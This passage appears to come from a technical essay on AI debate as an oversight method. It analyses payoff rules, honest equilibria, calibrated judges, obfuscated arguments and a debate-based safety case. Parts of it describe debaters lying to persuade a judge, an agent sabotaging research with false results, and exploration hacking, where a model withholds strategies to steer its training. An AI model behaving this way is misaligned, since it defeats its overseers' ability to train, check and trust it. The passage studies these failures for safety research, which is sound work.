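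Debaters also differ from traders because they cannot set the probability themselves and can improve it only through the judge. A judge who takes square roots would encourage the same exaggeration at each step as at the end. The market theorems do not cover that case because they assume that participants interpret each other's reports correctly.

### When there is no answer key

Calculating either payoff requires knowing the correct answer. For some questions, a developer only has to wait to learn it, as with Turtel and colleagues' forecasts, which concerned events that resolved within 7 to 90 days. But it may never be possible to observe how a country would have fared without a particular policy.

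Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using a later participant's opinion in place of the outcome. People report probabilities one at a time, each seeing all the earlier reports, and after every report the market closes with some fixed probability. The final report becomes the reference. If it is r, a person who moved the probability from a to b receives

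r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

This is the average of the market scoring rule's two possible payments, using r as the probability that the answer is yes. The last few people get a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the reference.

If a participant could not influence r, its best report would be the value it expected r to take. When everyone is rational and starts from the same prior, that value is the participant's own belief, provided it reports honestly and the final person believes it. But the final person sees the report, so the participant may gain by misleading them. It also has an incentive to push them toward certainty, because confident agreement scores better than uncertain agreement. If we ignore the subtraction for the previous report, agreement on 0.8 gives a log score of −0.50, and agreement on 0.99 gives −0.06.

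Srinivasan and colleagues dilute that influence by putting enough independent information between a participant and the reference. They prove a limit on how far a participant's expectation of the final report can differ from its own belief, and the limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional person. If everyone has a signal that is right 80% of the time, then by their formula 21 more people are enough to bring the limit below 0.01.

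With enough such people, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, but there are others. In one, everyone repeats the opening probability whatever they know. All payments are then zero, because nobody improves on anyone else's report, and participants expect more than that from honest reporting. In another, participants swap the meanings of yes and no throughout. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these equilibria less plausible and call for experiments to test whether the mechanism works in practice.

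An ordinary debate does not meet their conditions. It has two debaters, and the judge may know little about the question beyond what they say, so nothing dilutes their influence. Suppose a designer used the judge's final credence as the reference and paid for every improvement since an opening credence of 0.5. Between them, the debaters would receive 0.19 if the judge finished at 0.8 or 0.2, and 0.64 if the judge finished at 0.99 or 0.01. Together they would gain by making the judge certain of either answer, whether or not it was correct.

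## When is arguing for the true answer an equilibrium?

The linear payoff does not depend directly on which answer is true, so a debater paid this way has a reason to defend the true answer only if the judge tends to end up assigning true answers a higher probability.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and both debaters know which is which. Each chooses an answer without seeing the other's choice, and then they argue. Each receives the linear payoff if their answers differ, or one half if they chose the same answer.

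Truth's value, V, is the average linear payoff of the side arguing for the true answer when both sides argue as well as they can. The other side then averages 1 − V. V is a single number because the argument is a constant-sum game, and every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same average payoff. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this fact to analyze the choice of answer separately from the argument that follows. If the debaters can predict how well each side would do, and speaking order is random, a small table of payoffs is enough to analyze the choice.

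| | Opponent defends the true answer | Opponent defends the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debater defends the true answer | 1/2 | V |
| Debater defends the false answer | 1 − V | 1/2 |

The earlier examples, in which the judge gave an honest debater 0.8 or 0.4 against a liar, are special cases of this table. In both columns, defending the truth yields V − 1/2 more than defending the falsehood. So if V is above one half, defending the truth is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium. If V is below one half, the same holds for the falsehood. If V is exactly one half, the debaters have no reason to prefer either.

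The result can still hold when a debater is unsure which answer is right. Suppose a debater is 70% sure of an answer and will find out whether it is right only during the argument, and V is 0.8 whichever answer is true. By defending that answer against the other, the debater earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 on average, so it does best by defending the answer it thinks more likely.

V can differ from question to question, so a high average can hide questions on which lying is the better strategy. If V is 0.8 on four fifths of questions and 0.3 on the rest, the average is 0.7. Debaters who couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart would defend the truth on all of them. Further training might teach them to recognise the difference, and they would then lie on the fifth of questions where V is 0.3.

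### More than two answers

When there are several false answers, the truth has a separate value against each. If all of these values are above one half, the only equilibrium is still for both debaters to be honest. Both have the same options, so each must earn one half on average in any equilibrium. If one of them sometimes lied, the other could earn more than one half by always telling the truth.

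However, defending the truth may no longer be the best reply to every opponent. Suppose a debater earns 0.6 by defending the truth against either of two false answers, B and C, but 0.9 by defending C against B. If the opponent keeps defending B, the debater does best by defending C. Training could therefore move a debater from one false answer to another before it reached the truth.

One persuasive falsehood is enough to stop honesty from being an equilibrium. If the truth earns only 0.4 against a false answer B, either of two honest debaters would gain by switching to B. Suppose another false answer, C, earns 0.6 against B, and the truth earns 0.6 against C. Each answer then loses to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium each debater picks one of the three at random, so its opening answer is true only a third of the time.

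Irving and colleagues applied this demanding standard in their experiment with handwritten digits. They used a search program to approximate optimal play, matched the true digit against all nine false ones, and counted an image as a success only if the honest side beat every lie. With six pixels revealed, the honest side did so on 88.9% of images. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. They suspect this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not rule out an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

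### When debaters cannot choose their side

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement and told it not to concede or abandon that statement. V still describes what each side earns in such a debate, but it no longer determines who lies. We can use the experiment to estimate V, and then use that estimate to predict what debaters would do if they could choose which statement to defend. The estimate will be too high if training could make the debaters better at defending false answers.

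Irving and colleagues see free choice as safer because it does not force any debater to practise deception. Assigning sides trains one debater in every pair to defend a falsehood, but it also keeps the other in practice at refuting lies.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which models learned what kind of person the judge was and then chose which position to defend on questions with no agreed answer. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. On questions with a true answer, a similar tendency would raise V if the models' beliefs were usually right.

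When one model proposes an answer and another has to criticise it, the proposer compares the credence a true answer would keep after criticism with the credence the most defensible false answer would keep. Honesty is the better strategy if the true answer would keep more, whether or not that is above one half. If a harsh judge ends at 0.4 for true answers and 0.3 for false ones, honesty earns more even though the proposer usually loses. Lying earns more if the judge ends at 0.8 for true answers but 0.85 for one well-built falsehood. If there are only two answers and the critic must defend the one the proposer rejected, the proposer earns V by telling the truth and 1 − V by lying. Honesty is then better when V is above one half, as before, but the gain from it is twice as large.

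A critic who has to attack cannot be honest about a correct proposal, so whether an equilibrium in this design is honest depends only on the proposer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise defines its protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the model that answers is right on almost all questions.

### Why free messages give the truth no advantage

The remaining question is what could push V above one half. Being true is not enough by itself. Suppose that messages affect payoffs only through the judge's probability, that the judge cannot check them, and that a debater can send the same messages whichever answer is true. Suppose also that the judge gives "yes" an average probability of 0.6 when both sides argue as well as they can. If the true answer changed from "yes" to "no", the available messages, the judge's reactions and the payoffs would all stay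 the same, so "yes" would still average 0.6. Debaters free to choose a side would therefore always argue for "yes". If "yes" and "no" are true equally often, the true answer averages 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, so its overall average is exactly one half.

The judge's prior knowledge can raise that average without making either debater honest. If yes is right on 80% of questions and the judge always reports 0.8 for yes, the true answer gets an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The judge would have done as well without hearing the debate, and both debaters still say yes on the 20% of questions where the answer is no. Irving and colleagues give the simplest case of this problem, which is that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

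Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model competitive debate as cheap talk before a judge who interprets messages correctly. They prove that the debate always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information about the answer, so competition alone does not guarantee an improvement over no debate. They add that better equilibria may exist, since some experiments have found debate informative.

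Under the strict conditions above, every equilibrium of the free-message game gives the "yes" side the same average credence whether yes is true or false. But a calibrated judge gives an answer more credence on average when it is true, unless its credence never changes. A calibrated judge in this game would therefore have to report the same number after every debate. Debates that inform such a judge must break one of the conditions. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge could see which quotations were genuine.

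A judge who reads messages badly can end up worse off than with no debate. Chen, Niu and colleagues instructed pairs of models to compete over whether another model's response contained an error. On a measure that gives extra weight to missed errors, four of the six pairs did 14 to 45 points worse than the better model in the pair did alone. The debaters often made up evidence or overstated their case.

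The conditions for honest argument can also fail because of what the judge knows. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models an expert who knows the value of some quantity and a quack who knows nothing about it. Each names a value and wants the judge to pick them as the expert. The judge has a rough private indication of the true value and can rule out any claim that conflicts with it. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth. When both claims fit the judge's indication, the judge favours the more extreme one, which removes the temptation to play safe with a moderate claim.

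A lying debater is usually harder to catch than this quack, because it may know the truth as well as its opponent does and can choose a falsehood close enough to the truth to fit what the judge knows.

### Evidence and refutation

Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists five reasons to listen to someone who is openly trying to persuade. The speaker may share an interest with the listener, have a reputation to protect, or have committed in advance to a way of reporting. Some messages may be easier to send when they are favourable and true, and some information may be verifiable. The linear payoff rules out a shared interest, and reputation matters little when debates are scored separately. The argument for honest debate relies mainly on the last two reasons.

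If the debaters can show the judge the coin, whoever has the right answer will do so, and V is 1. If they can show it in only 40% of debates, V averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, but arguing for the true answer still has no advantage in the other 60%.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition brings out verifiable information of this kind. Their results depend on how sophisticated the judge is. Suppose a single adviser holds the coin and wants the judge to believe it landed heads. A judge who knows the adviser could show the coin should treat a refusal as a sign of tails, and needs no second adviser. A less sophisticated judge might learn nothing from the refusal. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect such a judge, but that it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication when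 the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of the conditions by saying that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, someone wants it known.

Under the linear payoff, two debaters defending opposite answers meet that condition, because the one with the true answer always gains by proving it. But genuine evidence may not prove an answer. In the debate about the travelling family, both debaters quoted the story accurately, and the quotation about having many babies made the missionary answer plausible.

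The truth can have an advantage even when both sides have genuine evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually helped or hurt productivity. One economist can cite 32 historical cases and the other only 8, but the politician has time to read only four from each. Any four genuine cases look much like any other four, so the politician announces an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy it.

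If each economist had to submit only one case, and the politician ranked all the cases at random and chose the economist whose case ranked higher, the side with 32 cases would win 80% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer prove that errors can shrink much faster as the ratio grows if the debaters know each other's evidence. Their judge has to commit to the rule in advance and know what evidence each side might have in each possible situation, which is hard for a judge who knows less than the debaters.

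Vaccari (2023) studies a case between free messages and hard evidence, in which two equally informed and opposed advisers can make false claims but are penalized for them. In AI debate, the main penalty for lying is the risk of refutation. The 2018 premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie amounts to a claim that this risk is high enough to deter lying. Suppose the judge's final probability for the true answer is 0.9 if the honest debater exposes the lie and 0.3 if it does not. Then V is above one half only if the honest debater exposes the lie more than a third of the time. Successful attacks on true answers would raise that threshold.

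Irving and colleagues illustrate how a refutation can end in a claim the judge can check. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who cannot see the photograph. The honest player points to the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the small rectangle they have marked. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel. The honest player may not even need to reveal it. A player who knows that the other has misdescribed a pixel can win by revealing it, so failing to reveal it amounts to conceding. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult.

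### When debate finds the truth in a simple model

Kovařík and Carey built a model called feature debate to work out how often evidence of this kind is enough. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature. Each picks an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them correctly on the revealed features, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.

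At the end of the debate, the judge estimates the answer. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the estimate, and gains points for the opponent's distance. If the debaters answer 1 and 0 to a yes-or-no question and the judge's estimate is p, the first receives 2p − 1 and the second receives 1 − 2p. This is the linear payoff on a different scale. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth promoting if optimal play always leads to the correct answer, and measure a debate's error by how far the winning answer can be from the truth.

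If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate is truth promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With more features, the error can still be small if most of them have little effect on the answer. In one version, each argument reveals a single binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. If each debater makes 100 arguments, the error is at most about a thousandth of the largest difference the features could make to the answer.

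Without such a limit, one feature too many can be enough for the worst possible error. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen:

- **One side has more to prove.** Suppose the answer is yes only if ten conditions all hold, each with an even chance, and all ten do hold. An honest debater with five turns can confirm five of them, which leaves the judge at 1/32, or about 0.03. The liar only has to talk about something else.
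- **The evidence means nothing until it is complete.** If the question is whether an odd number of conditions hold, the judge stays at 0.5 until the last one comes out. With different prior beliefs, the judge may swing confidently from one answer to the other after every argument.
- **Objections take up the honest side's time.** A liar can reveal an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Mentioning the problem takes one turn, and so does explaining the solution. Some problems need several turns to answer, so the liar can use up the debate.

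Debates that weigh independent pieces of evidence are more reliable, because the judge can multiply the likelihood ratios and each side presents its strongest evidence. But short debates can still lead the judge to the wrong answer. Suppose ten pieces of evidence each favour yes by 2 to 1, and two pieces each favour no by 8 to 1. From even starting odds, all the evidence together favours yes by 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If each side may present only two pieces, the judge ends at 16 to 1 in favour of no. A limit of six pieces each would leave the judge at even odds.

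Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks last. In their model, if changing the speaking order would move the judge's estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, the debate's error is at least 0.2. A stable result is weaker evidence that a debate works, because in the example with twelve pieces of evidence, the order makes no difference and the short debate is still badly wrong.

The model may be too pessimistic because its debaters can only reveal individual features. Real debaters can also make broad claims. An honest debater could say that all ten conditions hold and challenge the opponent to name one that fails. Irving and colleagues show how much time this can save with the example of counting the prime numbers up to about a million. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too,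 and the opponent says which. After halving the range about twenty times, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey consider such broad claims critical to the success of debate. Biased judges and manipulation could make real debates worse than their model, but their paper leaves both to later work.

### From an exact equilibrium to a safety case

Training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Suppose it reaches an approximate one, in which neither debater could raise its average payoff by more than some small amount d. In the two-answer game, a debater gains V − 1/2 each time it replaces a lie with the truth, whatever its opponent does. If V is the same on every question and the debater lies on a share x of them, it gives up an average of x(V − 1/2) per question. This loss cannot exceed d, so x is at most d/(V − 1/2). With d at 0.01, the debater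 might lie on up to 10% of questions if V is 0.6, and up to 2.5% if V is 0.9. When V is very close to one half, the debater could lie on nearly every question and still be within this limit.

Buhl and colleagues make a claim of this limited form in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company that uses a debate-trained agent for research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. To call the agent safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

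1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes on no more than a small share of questions.
3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes low after the agent goes into use.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The fourth claim restricts where a company could use the agent. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 5,000 actions between resets, the company should expect about five bad actions. Five may be tolerable if sabotage would take fifty, but not if it would take one. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent's errors are the most harmful ones available to it.

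The first claim depends on several assumptions about training. It must be possible for debaters to play the game well with a realistic amount of computation, and training must be able to find such debaters. The debaters must also not avoid strategies that would earn more reward. A model might do this deliberately, for example by never trying a good counterargument in order to keep people from learning about it, so training could not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and describe the lack of a reliable safeguard as a major gap. One idea is to freeze the model that answers and keep training its opponent. If the frozen model's reward hardly falls, the opponent was probably not holding back a much better reply.

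The second claim depends on the game itself. A debater may be able to build an argument with a flaw that neither side has enough computing power to find (an "obfuscated argument"). Buhl and colleagues planned to prevent this with prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. If small changes in those probabilities would change the overall answer, the protocol returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Its guarantee of honesty is an average over many questions. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol with a proof that covers each question separately.

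Buhl and colleagues cannot measure mistakes directly without an answer key, so they compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible line of argument to its end and asks a human judge to settle each one. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The procedure could still give a wrong answer if a debater used the same word in two senses in separate lines of argument and no judge compared them.

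It could also go wrong because of the judges. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judgement scores the debates, so the developer has to assume that people make few systematic errors and that the imitation is accurate. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but not errors from shared biases or emotions. They suggest testing people on debates in mathematics and other fields with known answers, although success there may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they do not know how small the systematic errors would have to be. In the two-answer game, they would have to be small enough to leave V comfortably above one half.

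## What does a calibrated judge guarantee?

If the judge makes no systematic errors, truth's value is at least one half on average. How far it exceeds one half depends on how much the debates change the judge's probability.

### The average credence in a true answer

Take a large set of yes-or-no questions, and let π be the share whose right answer is yes. After each debate, the judge reports a credence p in yes. Suppose p is the true conditional probability given the transcript, so that yes is right in a share p of all debates with the same transcript.

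Over all the debates, p averages π. To average it over only the debates in which yes is right, we weight each report by how often yes is right when the judge makes it. That weight is p itself, so

E[p | yes is right] = E[p²]/π,

where E stands for an average. The variance of p, written Var(p), is its average squared distance from π, which makes E[p²] equal to π² + Var(p). Therefore

E[p | yes is right] = π + Var(p)/π.

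A variance is never negative, so a true yes ends on average with at least the credence it started with, and with more if any debate moves the judge. By the same steps, a true no averages (1 − π) + Var(p)/(1 − π). When yes and no are right equally often, both expressions equal

1/2 + 2 Var(p).

This is the average linear payoff of the side arguing for the truth. It is 0.5 for a judge who always reports 0.5, and 1 for a judge who is always certain and right.

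Suppose a calibrated judge reports 0.8 for yes after half of the debates and 0.2 after the other half. Every report is 0.3 away from 0.5, so the variance is 0.09 and the formula gives 0.68. A direct calculation gives the same result. The judge favours the true answer in 80% of debates, so the average probability it gives that answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The variance also measures how much the judge learns. A judge who starts at even odds expects a squared error (Brier score) of 0.25 before the debate and 0.16 after it, and the drop of 0.09 equals the variance. So any change that lowers a calibrated judge's expected Brier score raises truth's average payoff by twice that amount.

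When one answer is right more often than the other, truth can have a high average even if the judge learns nothing from the debate. Truth's average over all the questions is in this case π² + (1 − π)² + 2 Var(p). The earlier judge who reported 0.8 for yes whatever the debaters said also gave truth 0.68, but with zero variance, so truth's whole advantage came from the base rate.

### The same result in log-odds

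At even starting odds, the judge's final odds on yes equal the likelihood ratio of the transcript. The log-odds payoff is the logarithm of this ratio. If transcript t has probability P(t) when yes is right and Q(t) when no is right, then a debater arguing for a true yes receives, on average,

the sum over all transcripts of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)).

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For the judge who reports 0.8 or 0.2, the odds on the truth end at 4 to 1 in 80% of debates and 1 to 4 in the rest. The average base-2 logarithm of these odds is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. One bit doubles the odds, so an average of 1.2 bits corresponds to multiplying them by about 2.3. If the starting odds are not even, the average final log odds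 equal the divergence plus the logarithm of the starting odds.

These results predate AI debate. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that the average credence in the true answer never falls below its starting value, and the same holds for the logarithm of that credence. They trace the stronger, logarithmic result to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing.

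Their main example shows that the result guarantees little about a single case. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die lands on five a fifth of the time instead of a sixth. If the die is loaded, one throw still has an 80% chance of landing on another number, which lowers Alice's credence to 9.6%. A five raises it to 11.8%. Her credence that the die is loaded therefore rises to 10.06% on average, although it falls four times out of five.

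Francetich and Kreps also give a limit on how badly a run of evidence can mislead. When credence starts at even odds, their formula gives at most a 15% chance that credence in the true answer ever falls below 1%. A calibrated judge does much better on a yes-or-no question. Its final credence in the true answer is 1% or lower in at most about one debate in a hundred, because answers rated that low are hardly ever right.

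*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) studies how someone expects evidence to change the beliefs of a person she disagrees with. Anne and Bob start with different beliefs, but both know how likely each piece of evidence is under each answer. Anne expects the evidence to move Bob, on average, toward her own starting belief but not past it, and she expects better evidence to move him further. For yes-or-no questions, this result is equivalent to the first of Francetich and Kreps's results. With more possible answers, it needs further assumptions.

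Suppose a debater is 70% sure that the answer is yes, and a calibrated judge starts at 0.5. If the debate will move the judge to either 0.8 or 0.2, the judge's final credence in yes will average 0.68 if the answer is yes and 0.32 if it is no. The debater therefore expects a final credence of 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.57. This rises to about 0.63 if the debate will move the judge to 0.9 or 0.1, and to 0.70 if it will settle the question. An opponent who is 70% sure of no can expect the same final credences in no. Two debaters who each defend what they believe can therefore both expect to gain from a more informative debate, although only one of them can be right.

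If a judge interprets the evidence correctly, its credence in a true answer rises on average, even if its starting credence was inaccurate. For example, a judge who starts at 0.2 for an answer that is right half the time is not calibrated, but its credence still rises on average when the answer is true, though it may not reach one half.

### Averages and single questions

Suppose a judge reports a probability of 0.8 for one side in each of 1,000 debates, and that side is right in 800 of them. The judge is calibrated over the whole set, but the other 200 debates might all be about probability puzzles whose correct answers seem absurd at first. A debater defending the correct answer to one of these puzzles earns only 0.2, so a debater who learned to recognise them would earn more by defending the intuitive wrong answer.

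A judge who used everything in the transcript would notice the puzzles too and treat them as a separate group. Since π² + (1 − π)² is never below one half, the true answer would then receive an average probability of at least one half within any group the judge could recognise. But the debaters may know things the judge does not, including which answer is right. Suppose yes is right on 20% of questions, and a calibrated judge reports 0.5 for yes after a quarter of the debates and 0.1 after the rest. The judge then gives no an average probability of 0.84 when no is right, but gives yes an average of only 0.35 when yes is right. A debater who knew the answer was yes would earn more by arguing for no. Arguing for a surprising truth can therefore be the losing strategy even when the judge makes no systematic errors.

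Kovařík and Carey make the same distinction in their definitions. A debate promotes truth in expectation if it limits the average error over possible worlds, and in the worst case if it limits the error in every world and for every optimal way of playing.

It also distinguishes prover-estimator debate, which has an average guarantee, from the per-question protocol of Li and colleagues. In their protocol, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and says which are true. The opponent either wins the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few of them, or picks one to argue about next. The breakdown has a number ρ that measures this sensitivity, and an opponent who picks claims with the right probabilities has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. In the earlier example, where a debater claimed that two thirds of the papers in a field supported an assumption,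 ρ was 4.

If the argument goes three levels deep with ρ at 4, a single run misses a lie with probability at most 63/64, so about 300 runs would expose it with 99% probability. With 99 smaller claims at each step, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. The proof takes the judge's answers to the smallest claims as given, so the judge must be reliable on each of them. A calibrated judge who is right only 80% of the time would not be reliable enough.

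### Calibration depends on how the debaters argue

A judge is calibrated on some population of debates, and training changes that population. Suppose that in every debate exactly one side gives page numbers for its quotations, and that this side is right 80% of the time. The judge reports 0.8 for that side, so the honest side averages 0.68 and the lying side 0.32. If the lying side starts giving page numbers in every debate, and the judge reports 0.5 when both sides give them, the lying side's average rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56.

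Retraining the judge would restore its calibration, but not the earlier advantage of arguing for the truth. Once both sides always give page numbers, the numbers don't help the judge tell which side is right, and the side arguing for the truth earns one half. V, the value of the game to that side, was always one half, because it assumes that both sides argue as well as they can. The figure of 0.68 came from debaters who had not yet learned to do so.

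Calibrating the judge on fully trained debaters would solve only part of the problem. An equilibrium depends on what a debater would earn by deviating, and a deviation may produce a transcript that never occurs in equilibrium. Calibration requires the judge's probabilities to match observed frequencies, but there is no observed frequency for such a transcript, so a calibrated judge could still reward it generously.

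Hörner and Onuchic found a case where this does no harm. Their expert does best by telling the truth, even if the judge would always choose the expert after seeing two claims that both conflict with the judge's own information. By making a false claim, the expert loses more in ordinary cases, where it could have been chosen for telling the truth, than it gains when both claims conflict with the judge's information.

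Later evidence can also reduce what a debater gains by deviating. Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to someone who can exaggerate but loses something by doing so, and find that this person gains less from exaggerating when the listener will receive better information from elsewhere. Suppose a lie raises the judge's credence in a false answer from 0.5 to 0.8. If the judge then receives independent evidence that is right 95% of the time, the judge's final credence in the false answer averages 0.215 after the lie and 0.095 without it, so the gain from lying shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12.

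### The objection to honest judging

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski argued that a judge who simply reports honest beliefs gives debaters poor incentives, both while they are untrustworthy and after they have earned trust. In Demski's example, the debate is about a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two at a time. The debaters should keep halving the disputed part of the list, as in the prime-counting example, until they reach a pair the judge can add.

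Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so the judge has no reason to believe a sum it cannot check. By the end of the debate, it has verified only one small addition, which is weak evidence about the total. Catching a debater in a lie also does little to support the opponent's total, because the opponent makes frequent mistakes and may be wrong too. An honest judge therefore stays near its starting credence, and a debater who starts to argue better gets almost no extra reward.

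The later problem arises when one debater answers first and the second has to defend a different answer. Suppose the first debater is now right 99% of the time, and the judge has learned to report 0.99 for its answer after every debate. The judge is perfectly calibrated and gives the true answer 0.98 on average. But the first debater would also receive 0.99 for a false answer, so the reward no longer gives it any reason to stay honest. The judge would assume that most of the second debater's criticisms were false, and might treat even a proven mistake as irrelevant to the overall answer.

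Demski conceded that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but wanted an argument that one would. Two other rules seemed no better. If the judge accepts every claim that nobody refutes, the last speaker has an advantage. If the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, debaters have little reason to explain their answers, because every extra statement is another chance to be caught.

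Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, defended honest judging in the same discussion. Kosoy suggested that developers could first train the system on human debates, so that it did not depend entirely on the judge's early feedback. Kosoy also suggested paying each debater the judge's credence in its own answer minus the credence in its opponent's. For two opposing answers, this is the linear payoff on a different scale. If one debater always argues for yes and the other for no, the judge cannot infer from their roles who is right. Demski agreed that assigning sides would greatly reduce the problem, but added that it would no longer make sense to speak of a truth-telling equilibrium, because the debaters would not be choosing their answers.

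### Assuming that unchallenged claims could have been defended

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied to Demski with a different instruction for judges. When no time remains, the judge should give its best guess. When there is time for N more rounds and nobody has challenged a claim, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it over those N rounds. A debater who makes a claim it can't defend may get away with it at first, but the opponent eventually learns to challenge it.

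We can see the effect in a version of Kovařík and Carey's question with ten conditions. The answer is yes only if all ten hold, and each has an even chance. One debater claims that they all hold and confirms the first five in order. The opponent can win by revealing any condition that fails. If the opponent reveals none, the right credence depends on how often it would have missed a failure:

| Chance that the opponent misses a failure | Calibrated credence in yes |
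|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.76 |
| 0% | 1 |

The same transcript can thus justify almost any credence. The table also gives the opponent's reward for finding a failure, because finding one lowers the judge's credence in yes to zero. With an honest judge and an opponent who misses half of all failures, that reward is 0.06. A judge who follows Christiano's instruction reports close to 1 when nobody objects, so finding a failure earns nearly the full point, which gives the opponent about sixteen times as much incentive to improve.

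But the judge is badly calibrated at the start. It reports near certainty in debates where yes is right only 6% of the time. As the opponent improves, the assumption becomes true and the judge's reports approach honest ones. Christiano expected the judge's reports to match honest ones if debate works and judges know it works, but described this as a consequence of debate working, not as part of the argument that it works.

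*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, which departed further from honest judging of the original question. People debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Each side made a short argument, objected to the other's, and then conceded or challenged each objection. If a challenge remained, the next round covered only one disputed objection, and whoever won the final round won the whole debate. If the debaters stopped early because neither was challenging an objection, the judge had to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that no obvious ones were missing.

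Christiano's reply doesn't settle how much a judge can infer from a claim that would survive N rounds, which he called "basically the open research question". He noted that even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much by continuing. Two conflicting claims might both survive.

Barnes and colleagues had already found a serious version of this problem in obfuscated arguments. An opponent who could not find the flaw had nothing specific to challenge, and the rules led the judge to accept the argument. In the example with ten conditions, the opponent would remain likely to miss a failure however long training continued.

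*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a guarantee that applies when no conclusion depends on a small set of evidence and the answering model makes only claims whose truth it can determine. The trained model is then correct with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance, so ε = 0.01 gives at least 95%. If no suitable argument exists, the model's average payoff falls below a known threshold, so the developer can tell that training has not succeeded.

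### Committing to a rule in advance

Under Christiano's instruction, the judge follows a rule even when its honest belief would be different. Heckett and Conitzer study rules of this kind in general. Their judge knows how likely each situation is and which arguments it allows. Before the debate, the judge publishes a table that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters know the table and argue accordingly.

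A debater gets the same average reward from a chance of winning as from a credence of the same size used directly as the reward. But the designer chooses the chances of winning for the behaviour they encourage, and they need not match anyone's belief. Chances between 0 and 1 can be useful. Heckett and Conitzer give an example in which the best table has an error rate of 5%, while every table that always names an outright winner has an error rate of at least 5.6%.

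The best table can be hard to find. A computer can quickly compute the error rate of any given table, but deciding whether an error-free one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. When the correct side has many more arguments available, a random table may be enough. In the minimum-wage example, one economist has 32 cases, the other has 8, and each submits four. The politician marks a small random fraction of all possible sets of four. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and a coin toss made in advance decides the winner for each pair of marked sets. If the economists know each other's evidence, the one with more cases can almost always find a marked set that beats everything the other can submit. At least one table of this kind picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

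If the economists do not know each other's evidence, the politician can apply the random ranking from the earlier example to sets of four cases. The economist with 8 cases has 70 possible sets and the other has 35,960, so the average error is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

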